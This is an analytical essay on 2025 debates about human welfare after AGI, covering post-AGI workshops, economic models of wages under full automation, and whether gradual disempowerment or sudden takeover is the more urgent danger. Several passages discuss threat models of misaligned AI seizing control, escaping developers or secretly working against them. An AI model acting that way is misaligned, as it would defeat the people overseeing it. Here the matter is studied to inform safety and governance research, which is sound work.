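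Effective altruists tend to judge actions by their consequences for individuals. A commenter who worked on gradual disempowerment thought that some of the new problems, such as how AI changes culture, needed another way of thinking. The commenter probably wouldn't choose to double the number of people in these fields if the newcomers all leaned towards consequentialism. MacAskill agreed that many kinds of people should work on the problems, but he thought it better for effective altruists to start, since almost nobody was working on them.

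Most of the new areas also had almost none of the training fellowships, mentors and employers that AI safety had, and another commenter feared that inexperienced people would push such young fields in bad directions. MacAskill had also noted this lack of capacity in the essay and expected most people to wait until there were organisations to join. A grant-maker at Open Philanthropy said the funder was open to supporting more of these areas than it was receiving applications for.

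## July and December 2025: what researchers asked about society after AGI

On 14 July 2025, researchers at a one-day workshop during a large machine-learning conference in Vancouver discussed what happens to people once AI can do everything they can. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, lists the organisers as David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, who had all helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. Duvenaud, Douglas and Kulveit ran a second workshop with two colleagues in San Diego on 3 December. Between the two workshops, economists held a conference at Stanford on much the same subject and explained its timing far more explicitly.

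### What the organisers assumed

*Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announced a July meeting that would address how to "safeguard human interests after AI surpasses human abilities". The organisers wanted to draw on political theory, economics, history, research on cooperation between AI systems, and mechanism design, which is the study of rules that lead self-interested people to good outcomes. They asked whether aligning each AI with a single person might be enough to solve global coordination problems, and what evidence could show which path the world is on. They didn't say when AI would surpass human abilities.

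In *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, the December workshop's organisers said they were assuming that AI will "eventually be transformative" and that advanced AI will be "controllable or alignable".

The announcements use the word "eventually", which could mean 2028 or 2070, so they don't support the claim that short timelines prompted the workshops. The organisers had a more obvious motive, since they had just published a paper on the subject and wanted other people to work on it. Short timelines may still have helped attract attendees. The Schwartz Reisman Institute, which supported the July workshop, began its account of the day by saying that progress toward superintelligence was accelerating. That reason is based on visible progress in AI, which could have changed both the forecasts and the planning.

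The second assumption, that advanced AI is controllable, rules out seizures of power by misaligned AI systems and leaves mostly structural dangers or seizures of power by humans to discuss. The December programme therefore isn't evidence that attendees had stopped worrying about AI takeover, and some of them clearly hadn't. One of the organisers wrote afterwards that part of the group thought alignment was easy and wanted to solve everything else, while others thought it was hard and hoped the discussion would make people realise they should halt AGI altogether.

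The second group rejected one of the workshop's two premises but had a good reason to attend. If the world after AGI looks bad for humans even when alignment works, that is another argument against building it. The organiser called the two groups "strange bedfellows" and thought the tension between them was one of the more productive ones.

### Can good values compete?

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave the first of the two keynotes in July and then a longer version in San Francisco the same month. In *Video and transcript of talk on “Can goodness compete?”* (2025), he began with an easier question, whether human workers can compete with AI. He said that in the long run they can't, for almost any kind of work. He was unimpressed by the reply that people will always want human priests and poets, since it assumes that people will still be able to pay them.

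But human values might stay competitive even if human labour doesn't. Suppose parents hire a security guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, but it serves the parents' values. An AI could play the same role, earning money and fighting off rivals as ruthlessly as any other AI, then handing over the resources for its owner to spend on whatever they care about. Carlsmith thought this picture was strange in many ways, but he accepted it for the sake of argument to ask whether good values would still be at a disadvantage.

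Carlsmith thought people confused two ways in which they might be. In an arms race, both sides build huge arsenals although both would prefer small ones. Both lose, so both have a reason to agree to stop, and better technology may make such agreements easier to keep. He was optimistic about avoiding many problems of this kind.

He was more worried about failures of what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness and a competing AI that wants to fill it with paperclips both need resources first, and they can gather them in the same way. They differ only in what they eventually do with those resources. If the assumption holds, people with good values are at no disadvantage, because they can copy whatever strategies work.

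Carlsmith's counterexample is an agent he called a locust, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. No agent that wanted the galaxy for something would do that, not even a paperclip maximiser. Copying the locusts' strategy means destroying the thing you were competing for. You can't negotiate with them either, because they don't care about avoiding the waste.

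A 1% growth advantage becomes decisive if it compounds. If two populations start equal and one multiplies 1% faster in every generation, the faster-growing one outnumbers the other by about a thousand to one after 700 generations.

Carlsmith also gave less exotic examples. An agent that refuses to lie or steal has fewer options than one that doesn't. An agent that has to protect frail biological humans has a weakness its rivals lack, and one that stops to ask whether its strategy causes suffering may lose to one that never considers it. Carlsmith pointed out that a common reply, that liberal societies have out-competed dictatorships, rests on about a hundred years of history, which is very little evidence about all possible ways of organising a society.

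The classic remedy is to limit the competition, for instance by forbidding anyone to create locust-like agents or by capping growth and military power. Somebody has to enforce those limits everywhere, more or less forever. Carlsmith compared this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him, but still concluded that the best futures would probably need a good deal of this control. This is awkward for anyone who worries about structural harms, because the remedy looks a lot like the concentration of power that other people were trying to prevent.

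Carlsmith was worried, but he suggested that a world of locusts might not be worthless. Locusts would have to be extremely intelligent to build spaceships and fight each other, and they would be conscious if any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. He didn't think this was safe enough to rely on. A reader of Carlsmith's talk on the Effective Altruism Forum thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defence is easier than attack in space, in which case locusts couldn't take what others hold. By that estimate, ignoring locusts altogether would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. But the 80% is a guess about warfare between galaxies, with little evidence behind it.

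In December, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra gave a talk on how human values might survive in a world of many competing AI systems. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) is the transcript. One of the organisers took from it that other animals share many human values, which suggests that competition tends to produce these values rather than simply erode them. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, disagreed. Affection, play and curiosity may have served animals well, but the commenter didn't think competition would favour them most after AGI, when the competitors could merge or copy themselves. This seems like a serious objection, because animals evolved friendship when they couldn't copy themselves, and competitors that can might not need friends.

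Carlsmith said he was talking about the very long term, not the next hundred years. His argument would not change if AGI came in 2060.

### When states compete for strength

Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, made a similar argument about governments in July, based on joint work with Allan Dafoe. According to Schaeffer's notes, MacInnes argued roughly that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes with other societies, and that over time competition eliminates the institutions that compete badly. On this view, a new technology that seems harmless can make people worse off if it gives an advantage to institutions that treat them badly.

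Schaeffer wrote that he couldn't tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes or is clearly wrong". The premises are close to platitudes, but the conclusion is more surprising, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, a state survives only if its strength is within one point of the strongest state's.

| | Welfare before | Strength before | Welfare after | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
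| Free state | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Police state | 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |

Before the technology arrives, free states and police states can both survive, so people can live in a free state with a welfare of 8. The technology makes the free state richer and stronger. But it makes the police state two points stronger than the free state, so only police states survive and welfare falls to 3.

The historical example is metalworking. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could carry bronze weapons, and it dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large parts of the population, and power spread out again. Kulveit and colleagues quote the general rule from a 2024 paper by MacInnes and others: "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

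All of this depends on how fierce competition is. If weaker states can survive for centuries, as many have, they have room to be kind. The idea predates the forecasts of 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse trace their discussion of "value erosion" in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* to unpublished notes that Dafoe wrote in 2019.

Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, replied directly after MacInnes. Patell used evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread or die out depending on how well they do against the others around them. Biologists developed the theory, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains, the "evolution" can also be cultural. Patell argued that under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete, there is an equilibrium in which citizens keep their welfare.

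A small invented game, which isn't Patell's model, shows one way the number of states could matter. Each government either looks after its citizens or sacrifices their welfare for military strength. The numbers measure how well the first government does.

| | Rival looks after its citizens | Rival goes for strength |
|---|---|---|
| Look after citizens | 4 | 0 |
| Go for strength | 3 | 2 |

If the rival looks after its citizens, the best reply is to do the same, because 4 is better than 3. So if both states start out treating people well, neither gains by changing. (If both start out going for strength, neither gains by changing either, so the good outcome is possible but not guaranteed.)

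Now suppose a government can't be sure what its rivals will do, and a single hostile rival is enough to ruin it. If p is the chance that all its rivals look after their citizens, then looking after its own is worth 4p on average, and going for strength is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Looking after citizens is better only when p is above two-thirds. If each rival has a 90% chance of looking after its citizens, p is 90% with one rival, 73% with three and 66% with four, so the government goes for strength once it has four rivals.

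A world where only the United States and China matter, as in AI 2027, might therefore be safer in this respect than one with many powerful states. But the game assumes that a government gains something by treating its citizens well, and AGI threatens that assumption more than any other. In an interview with Wiblin recorded on 21 August 2025, Duvenaud said that Western states had treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". If citizens no longer produce anything or fight in wars, the 4 in the table may shrink. If it falls below 3, going for strength is better whatever the rival does, and having only two states no longer helps.

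Duvenaud thought governments would also have a new reason to crack down on protest. He argued that states can tolerate people blocking roads today because most protesters have to go to work in the morning. If 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do, he said, a government that allowed protest as freely as governments do now would collapse.

### Economists start from the companies' forecasts

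The economists met at Stanford in September at a conference run by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek begin *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* by reporting that leading laboratories and researchers expect AI to match or exceed human abilities within the coming decade, and that some company leaders expect this in less than five years. Erik Brynjolfsson opened the conference by asking participants to "suspend disbelief", assume that something like Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" already existed, and work out what it would mean for their own field.

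This is much better evidence for the causal claim than either workshop, because the organisers name the forecasts as a reason for doing the work. It also shows that the work depended little on the forecasts being right. Agrawal and colleagues say only that the scenario has a "non-zero probability" and would matter enormously, which would justify a conference even to someone who expected AGI in 2050.

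The forecasts that influenced these researchers mostly predated 2025. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an NBER article from late 2024, Anton Korinek cited company leaders. Sam Altman had said superintelligence might come "within a few thousand days", and Amodei expected transformative AI by 2027 or sooner. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton thought it possible before the end of the decade. Korinek mentioned the uncertainty and the critics who thought AI was overhyped, but he considered it crucial for economists to study the consequences. He added that he, Ajay Agrawal and Brynjolfsson had recently laid out a research agenda.

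*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), a working paper by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists nine "Grand Challenges": growth, innovation, the distribution of income, decision-making power, shifts in economic power between countries, the spread of information, safety, people's well-being and the course of the transition. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their argument that the work is urgent because AI is improving faster than institutions, skills and economic models can adapt, and that the greatest risks "of the coming decade" lie in this gap.

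Economists had been studying AI for years, and NBER held its first conference on the subject in 2017. The earlier work was mostly about narrow systems that are good at particular tasks, while the 2025 papers start from AI that can do nearly everything, which leads to some odd conclusions. Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, for example, revisit Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning fails because no planner can gather all the knowledge scattered among millions of people. If AI can gather it, central planning might become more efficient than markets, and who controlled the AI would matter a great deal. Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet find that if AI passes on information perfectly, nobody has much reason to produce new information, so people may stop producing it.

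### Restrepo's economy without essential workers

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the clearest account of what happens to wages. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with computers, given enough computing power, which for physical work includes the energy to run machines. It may not be worth doing every kind of work this way, because computing power is limited at any moment, and using it to replace a poet means not using it for something else.

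Restrepo divides work into two kinds. "Bottleneck" work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else it becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include producing energy, growing food, science and national security. The economy can grow without more "supplementary" work, such as literature, crafts and hospitality, even though people may enjoy it. He suggests that his own profession, academic economics, may be supplementary.

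His main result is that AI eventually takes part in *all* bottleneck work. This seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, which Amodei had used to explain why people might keep their jobs for a while. That principle suggests that even if AI is better at everything, it should specialise in some of this work and leave the rest to humans.

If essential work were divided between AI and humans, the AI part would grow with computing power, while the human part would stay about the same size because the number of humans hardly changes. The human part would soon hold back everything else, so using computers for that work too would become very valuable. This would continue until no essential task depended on humans alone.

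From then on, a worker is worth the computing power that the worker saves. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output is

Y = A × (Q + C × H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the number of workers, C is the computing power needed to replace one of them, and A is how much output a unit of computing power produces. Before AGI, more computers made each worker more productive. Now workers and computers simply add up. Each worker earns A × C, which doesn't depend on Q at all.

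Take 100 workers, let it cost 10 units of computing power to replace each of them, and set A to 1.

| Computing power | Total output | Wage of each worker | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 9,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 10% |
| 99,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 1% |

The economy grows fiftyfold, but wages neither rise nor fall. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of the computers. The cost of computing power also limits pay for supplementary work. If writing poems by hand paid more than the computing power needed to do it, someone would automate it, so pay for human poets stays below that cost.

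Restrepo shows that average wages in this world end up higher than before AGI. His model therefore doesn't predict mass poverty, though some people's skills could lose most of their value. According to Fortune's (2026) account of the paper, most work may never be automated because it isn't important enough. That is a fair reading of part of the paper, but it is less comforting than it sounds, since the remaining jobs are left to people because their labor is so cheap.

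The model depends on AI being able to do every essential task at some finite cost. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes this assumption. If computers can never do some essential physical tasks, or can do them only at an enormous cost, humans remain a bottleneck, and their share of income settles at a positive level. Restrepo's most striking result therefore depends on robotics. Neil Thompson and two other economists discussed Restrepo's paper at the conference. They called its predictions "striking" and praised him for defining AGI in economic terms, because this makes it possible to argue precisely about the effects (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*).

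Restrepo describes where the economy ends up after AGI arrives and computing power has grown enough, but he doesn't say when that will happen. He estimates that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so the world's computers are equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If replacing a person takes a whole brain's worth of computing, computing power would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion people. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse used, that would take about 12 years, or about 17 with the higher figure for the brain. This estimate is very rough, because replacing someone's work may take far less computing than imitating their brain. But it suggests that even if AGI arrived in 2027, workers might not lose most of their share of income until the late 2030s.

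### Prices, wages and the cost of a global income

Korinek brought this kind of economics to the San Diego workshop. In the transcript of his talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), he warned people with short timelines that they were mostly forecasting AI that does cognitive work. He estimated that only about 10 to 20% of the economy is purely cognitive. AI that did all of this work superbly would make that part of the economy far more efficient, but the rest would still need physical labor. He expected heavy investment in robots to follow.

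He also showed a simulation in which wages rise for most of the way to full automation. As machines take over some tasks, human labour becomes the scarce input in the others, and workers gain. Then, at about 80% automation, wages plummet and the gains go to the owners of capital. The 80% figure depends on one choice of parameters, and Korinek presented the scenario only as a possibility. If wages did follow this path, their rise wouldn't show that a collapse was far off.

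Korinek argued that falling prices help workers only if wages don't fall faster. He was replying to the claim, which technologists often make in answer to such worries, that AI will make everything cheap. If wages fall by 90% and the price of food falls by 50%, a worker can buy only a fifth as much food. He thought wages would probably fall faster than the price of energy, and food takes a lot of energy to produce. This also makes Restrepo's result less reassuring. Restrepo measures wages against the economy's total output, so an average wage above today's could still buy fewer necessities, especially if data centres compete for the land and electricity needed to produce them.

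If wages can't support people, governments could pay everyone an income. Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust, which works on how to share the wealth from AI, said in December that a proper global basic income would be enormously expensive. The organiser who reported this gave no figures, and at least one reader asked for them. By a rough calculation, paying $10 a day to 8.2 billion people would cost about $30 trillion a year, around a quarter of current world output.

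Another reader did not see this as a problem, because AI will create so much wealth that even 1% of the AI companies would give everyone on Earth a much better life. That could be true eventually. The economy would have to be about 26 times its present size for 1% of world output to cover $10 a day per person. If it doubled every two years, roughly the pace Altman once predicted for falling prices, it would reach that size in a little over nine years.

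The organiser answered that those years are the problem, because a global income would need enormous taxes before the growth arrives, and once it arrives, the people who need the income will have lost the leverage to demand it. Existing taxes won't help much, since governments now raise most of their money by taxing labour. Korinek has proposed, with Lee Lockwood, that governments shift first to taxing consumption and later to taxing the accumulation of AI capital. But he said that only people on the political fringes took ideas such as a basic income seriously, which he thought was a pity if the disruption was going to be quick.

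Duvenaud saw a political problem even where the money for government payments exists. He argued that if everyone lived on payments from a fixed total, one person's gain would be another's loss, which isn't so when people earn their own living. He told Wiblin that recipients would be like "a bunch of baby birds cheeping", and each group would have a reason to argue that other people's way of life deserved less. He admitted that they could also join forces to demand a larger total, so this wasn't a "slam-dunk argument".

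### Duvenaud's verdict

After the July workshop, Duvenaud told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". The best plan he knew of was to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights would hold. A month later he gave a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values would be destroyed by 2100. (He chose the end of the century, and not a date soon after AGI, which fits his view that the slow part is the dangerous one.)

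Most of the proposals that speakers had made in July dealt with a small part of the problem. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, wanted to publish large collections of examples of AI behaving well, so that future models would learn from them as children learn from fables. Aviv Ovadya suggested giving people AI delegates to represent them in democratic decisions. The law researcher Kirthana Singh Khurana argued that keeping corporations in line with the public good is a problem similar to aligning AI, and audience members suggested studying how corporations go astray and how people have tried to correct them. Richard Ngo came closest to describing a good outcome. He expected future beings to differ hugely in intelligence and power, and hoped their relations would be like those between parents and children. According to Schaeffer, an audience member asked how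 to get such love and care started, and Ngo admitted in his answer that there was lots of work to do.

People in Restrepo's model earn more than they do today, but the model assumes a competitive market in which everyone receives the value of what they contribute and keeps what they own. Duvenaud doubts that these conditions would hold, so the model does not give him the plausible path he was missing. His example is the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but still ended up with little of the new wealth. He conceded to Wiblin that humans might go on collecting a small share forever, but thought they would be in a very weak position if anyone decided to stop paying them.

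He had hoped the workshops would show people that there was no plan, but he also feared they would "make it seem like experts are calmly handling the situation". He regretted not pushing the speakers to make more precise predictions, even implausible ones, because these would have helped the discussion and shown outsiders how undeveloped the field was.

The mood in December gave him some reason to worry. One organiser thought the group was at least beginning to converge on useful ways of looking at the problem, though nobody had a good answer to how the world could be nice for humans after AGI. An attendee remembered fairly little specific, technical discussion of the economics and politics, and thought this was mostly because it was nobody's job to think about them. The organiser also noticed that people who became more hopeful during the day had mostly done so because they saw others working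 hard on the problem, while those who became gloomier had been thinking about it themselves.

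## The 2025 dispute over which dangers short timelines make urgent

*Gradual Disempowerment* went online on 28 January 2025, about nine weeks before AI 2027, so the scenario can't have prompted the paper. Other short forecasts could have, but Kulveit and colleagues don't base their argument on one. They give no AGI date of their own in the main text, and the range they quote, 2030 to 2040, comes from another researcher, Andrew Critch. They warn that regulation may fall behind AI, but also stress that humans could lose their influence without any sudden advance.

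Earlier that month, in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn had started from a date instead. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He thought AI able to replace a top researcher might plausibly arrive by 2027, and he wrote a plan for AI companies.

The paper about institutions gave no date for AGI, and the plan that did give one did not address institutions, so they offer little support for the idea that near AGI makes structural harms more urgent than takeover. But people did argue for that idea in 2025, and some of their arguments hold up.

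### The case for structural harms

Finance ministries have little reason to plan for 2070, but AGI arriving in 2030 would affect people who are already at school and pensions that governments have already promised. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek used roughly this reasoning when they introduced their papers on the economics of AI with the companies' forecasts. Wiblin put a weaker version to Duvenaud in August 2025. He suggested that even someone who expects AI only to complement human workers for the next five or ten years should want a few people to look further ahead, in case there is a 5% chance of something more. Duvenaud agreed, complaining that most economists still used models in which machines end up as good complements to human labour, and told them "you're not doing your job".

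Shorter timelines are a good reason to plan for life after AGI, but they don't establish which dangers are most urgent, since they bring AI takeover closer by the same number of years. At most, they explain a change in how much attention each danger receives. Many researchers who feared takeover already took near-term AGI seriously and most economists didn't, so shorter forecasts could change more minds among economists.

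Duvenaud himself worried that humans might lose their influence before anyone could build institutions strong enough to protect them. He argued that people still had a lot of influence, because institutions mostly served them, but were bad at coordinating globally. As AI improved, he expected coordination to get easier and human influence to shrink. He wanted much better forecasting, governance and coordination before everyone concluded that "there's no alpha in humans" (alpha is investors' slang for returns above the market's).

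Brynjolfsson and his colleagues had made a similar point about institutions that adapt more slowly than AI, and MacAskill and Moorhouse about treaties that take years to negotiate. This argument does separate the two kinds of danger. In Hobbhahn's default scenario, an early research-level AI compresses 100 years of human safety research into less than a year. A parliament can't pass 100 years of legislation in a year, however good its advisers are, because people have to argue, vote and get used to the results. If Hobbhahn was even roughly right, AI will speed up alignment research in a way it can't speed up institutions, so work on institutions has to start earlier. But researchers have to make that AI trustworthy before they can rely on it for safety research, so that part of the technical work can't wait either.

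Forecasters who say that AGI will come "one day" can stop at the hope that researchers will solve alignment, but those who describe 2028, 2029 and 2030 have to say what happens next if they do. When the AI 2027 team did this, their scenario put a committee in charge of the world. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called the challenge that remains after alignment is solved the "Phase 2" problem. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, or they lose. In Phase 2, they have to find a stable arrangement in which humans control the future even though AI is better than they are at practically everything, by a growing margin.

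Mowshowitz thought humans would lose Phase 2 by default, even if AI systems obeyed their users and never colluded. He considered the paper's case too mild, if anything, because it left out that AI would take away people's ability to rebel physically, which has always limited how badly a ruler could treat them.

Hardly anyone at the companies seems to have thought far into Phase 2. Duvenaud wrote that over two years he had asked many people at the major labs for details of a good future after AGI, and almost nobody had given it much thought. The argument wasn't new in 2025. Mowshowitz had been trying to make it for some time "with little success", and he welcomed the paper mainly because it was more formal and might be taken more seriously. Short timelines may also have given him a more attentive audience.

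### The case for putting takeover first

Hobbhahn's timeline was among the shortest. His median forecast was that an AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027, that companies would have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers in 2028, and that by 2030 billions of superhuman AIs would work in every part of society, including politics and the military. He said that people with longer timelines should still give this scenario a real chance, perhaps more than 10%, and that it therefore needed a plan.

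He asked readers to imagine that an AI company told them it fully expected to build AGI by 2027 and would carry out any plan they gave it that didn't delay it by more than three months. His priorities were to keep the most capable models safe from theft or escape and to make sure that the first AI to greatly accelerate safety research wasn't secretly working against its developers. He compared this to asking whether a car could at least have brakes, before anyone thinks about airbags or seatbelts.

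The plan has nothing about keeping citizens influential because it assumes that politics can't change by 2027. Hobbhahn assumed that there would be no major international treaties and no big new laws in the United States or Britain before AGI, and that nobody would be willing to stop racing. A commenter on *What's the short timeline plan?* thought the assumption reasonable but pointed out that it excluded options such as work to make the American government more likely to get involved, or more useful if it did.

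Hobbhahn's plan was mostly about how to get to roughly 2028 without an irreversible disaster, and he did not argue in the post that structural harms matter less. He listed good international governance among the things he hoped for, and he called his assumptions conservative. The society he expected in 2030, with AI used throughout politics and the military, is about where the story told by Kulveit and colleagues begins. Still, his reasoning shows that people facing a short deadline first drop whatever depends on slow institutions, even though the slowness of those institutions was the reason for starting early.

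A better argument for putting takeover first depends on takeoff speed. Gradual disempowerment takes time because companies have to replace their workers, governments have to stop depending on taxes from wages, and culture has to change. If AI goes from human level to vastly superhuman within months, misaligned AI could seize control while most people still have jobs. Mowshowitz accepted this argument. He described gradual disempowerment as what happens "if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first", and thought many things could go wrong earlier and faster, especially if the first attempt to align a superintelligence failed.

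Duvenaud thinks so too, although he helped write the paper. He told Wiblin he thought the world would most likely get some way into gradual disempowerment, and then either alignment would fail or there would be "some just much faster takeover". He had led a team at Anthropic that tested whether models were aligned, and he was still very worried about ordinary loss of control. He said research on it was massively underfunded in absolute terms, and that work on how to align a whole civilisation was even more underfunded relative to its importance, but much harder to make progress on.

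He added that such work was less neglected in one sense, because nobody is against better institutions. But few people had redesigned institutions with language models as a new tool, and on the assumption that the result might decide whether humans kept any control at all. This is a fairly modest claim for someone who co-wrote the best-known structural paper of the year. He wanted more people to work on the problem, but he didn't say they should come from takeover research.

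### How many years "gradual" means

The argument from takeoff speed depends on gradual disempowerment being slow. Mowshowitz objected that "gradual" only contrasts the process with the standard story of a sudden takeover, just as people call a takeoff "slow" when it lasts a handful of years. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, thought the process could take 5 to 10 years, and Mowshowitz thought the point of no return could easily come sooner.

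That point may come long before anyone dies. The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, put human extinction 10 to 20 years away, because robots are hard to build, but thought an irrecoverable loss of control might be only one to five years off. He expected it to come through economic competition, AI that influences people's minds, or both. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon agreed about the timing but thought disaster less likely. Mowshowitz wouldn't rule out that the point had already passed. Anyone could by then download R1, a capable Chinese reasoning model, for free, and he thought it possible that people would be unwilling to take any remaining way out.

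Davidad's forecast is the clearest example from early 2025 of linking a short timeline to a structural danger. It also gives planners an earlier deadline. If people can lose their ability to correct course in 2028, a basic income introduced in 2032 may keep them fed but won't restore their influence.

Duvenaud expected the danger to develop more slowly, at least economically. He thought AI would at first make life better for the average person, and that people might then enjoy luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy grew around them. The economic danger would begin when land or energy became scarce again. By then, a family living on an acre of land might look "criminally decadent" to a society that could use the same resources to run millions of digital minds. He thought people might lose political power well before this.

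He imagined a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times as large as today's. How long that would take to reach depends on how fast the economy grows after AGI. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. It would take more than 230 years at 3% annual growth, roughly the world economy's current rate, but only about ten years if the economy doubled every year.

An invented example shows how much hangs on this. Suppose that, from the day AGI arrives, humans need n years to lose their influence by gradual means. Suppose also that in each of those years there is a fixed chance r that AI systems seize control outright. The chance that the erosion runs its course before any takeover is

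(1 − r)ⁿ

| Yearly risk of takeover | Erosion takes 5 years | Erosion takes 10 years | Erosion takes 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 46% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 21% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 3.5% |

If erosion takes 15 years, the chance that it finishes before a takeover is 74% at a yearly takeover risk of 2%, but only 3.5% at a yearly risk of 20%. Someone who believes the yearly risk is 2% should therefore worry a great deal about wages and elections, while someone who believes it is 20% should follow Hobbhahn. Mowshowitz's point about the word "gradual" also matters a lot, because at a 20% yearly risk, shortening the erosion from 15 years to 5 makes it about nine times as likely to finish first.

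Nobody knows the real numbers, but in 2026 one AI safety researcher put the chance of AI takeover within the next ten years at about 35%. Spread evenly, that is a little over 4% a year. At that rate, an erosion that takes 15 years would have about an even chance of finishing before a takeover. But the estimate includes years before AGI, when the risk is presumably lower, so the yearly risk after AGI should be higher.

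The date of AGI doesn't appear in the formula, so two people who expect AGI in 2028 can disagree about which danger is more urgent, and someone who expects it in 2060 can agree with either. The date could still matter indirectly by changing r or n. If AGI arrives before researchers know how to align it, r is higher, which favours the takeover model. If it arrives before governments have prepared, people may lose their influence faster, which lowers n and favours the structural model. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. Anyone who thinks near AGI favours structural threat models has to believe that an early date hurts institutions more than alignment, and I know of nobody who carefully compared the two in 2025.

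The example also treats the two processes as independent, and they probably aren't. In the full interview published by 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud described the loss of human influence as a likely "precursor" to something faster. People might lose touch with the state, the military might become mostly automated, and then a coup or some strange new kind of government could take over quickly. Another participant on the paper's side of the debate said that much of the reason for taking an interest in gradual disempowerment was that, like a race between companies, it makes takeover more likely.

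If the yearly risk of takeover is 2% for the first ten years, then rises to 20% for the last five because machines now do the work of soldiers and officials, the chance that erosion finishes first is 27%. It would be 74% if the risk stayed at 2%. In most of the extra takeovers, AI systems succeed because people had already given up the means to stop them, so a historian would probably blame both causes. This weakens the case for prioritizing work on one threat over the other, since a law that kept humans in charge of the army would help against both.

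### If AI spreads slowly

In April 2025, the same month as AI 2027, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology", which linked structural harm to long timelines instead of short ones. They expected AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, companies have to build products around it, and then people, organisations and laws have to change before it has much effect. They thought this would leave time to notice and correct most failures, and they were sceptical about sudden takeover by a superintelligence. If they are right, the dangers that deserve most attention are inequality, lost jobs, surveillance, concentrated power and the decay of democratic institutions.

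The people most hostile to short timelines were also among those who most wanted attention for structural harms. This counts against the claim that near AGI favours structural threat models, because it suggests that distant AGI favours them at least as much. Both sides agree that institutions matter, but Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind harms that societies can recover from, while Kulveit and colleagues fear a permanent loss of human influence.

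People inside effective altruism made a similar case. One writer, who leads automation projects at an engineering consultancy, thought five of MacAskill and Moorhouse's grand challenges would still be pressing if AGI didn't arrive until well after 2030: destructive technology, concentration of power, lock-in of values, competitive pressure, and abundance that only a few people share. The writer estimated that the consultancy could automate 50 to 60% of its work with existing models, given a year or two to install them properly. On this view, people should do the same things whatever the timeline, though timelines affect how quickly they should act.

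But slow adoption is also a problem for the idea of gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while humans lose ground, and calls it an unrealistic simplification to leave out how societies absorb a technology. The criticism seems fair but incomplete. *Gradual Disempowerment* does describe how companies and governments might resist. The disagreement is over its prediction that competition will defeat most of that resistance.

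Slow adoption makes n larger in the invented example. If erosion takes 30 years instead of 15 and the yearly risk of takeover is 2%, the chance that erosion finishes first falls from 74% to 55%. But if adoption is that slow, the risk of takeover may be much lower, since AI systems that don't run power stations and armies have less to seize. Voters would also have seven or eight elections in which to object. Slow adoption therefore leaves structural harms as the main worry, but also gives people the best chance of repairing them.

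### Whether everyone loses power or a few people keep it

Many researchers accepted that institutions serve people partly because institutions need people, but doubted that *all* humans would end up without power. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* counted Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger among those who thought the problem was real but "not really an existential threat by itself". In a separate discussion, Duvenaud conceded that "Ryan" had raised an obvious objection that the paper hadn't directly addressed.

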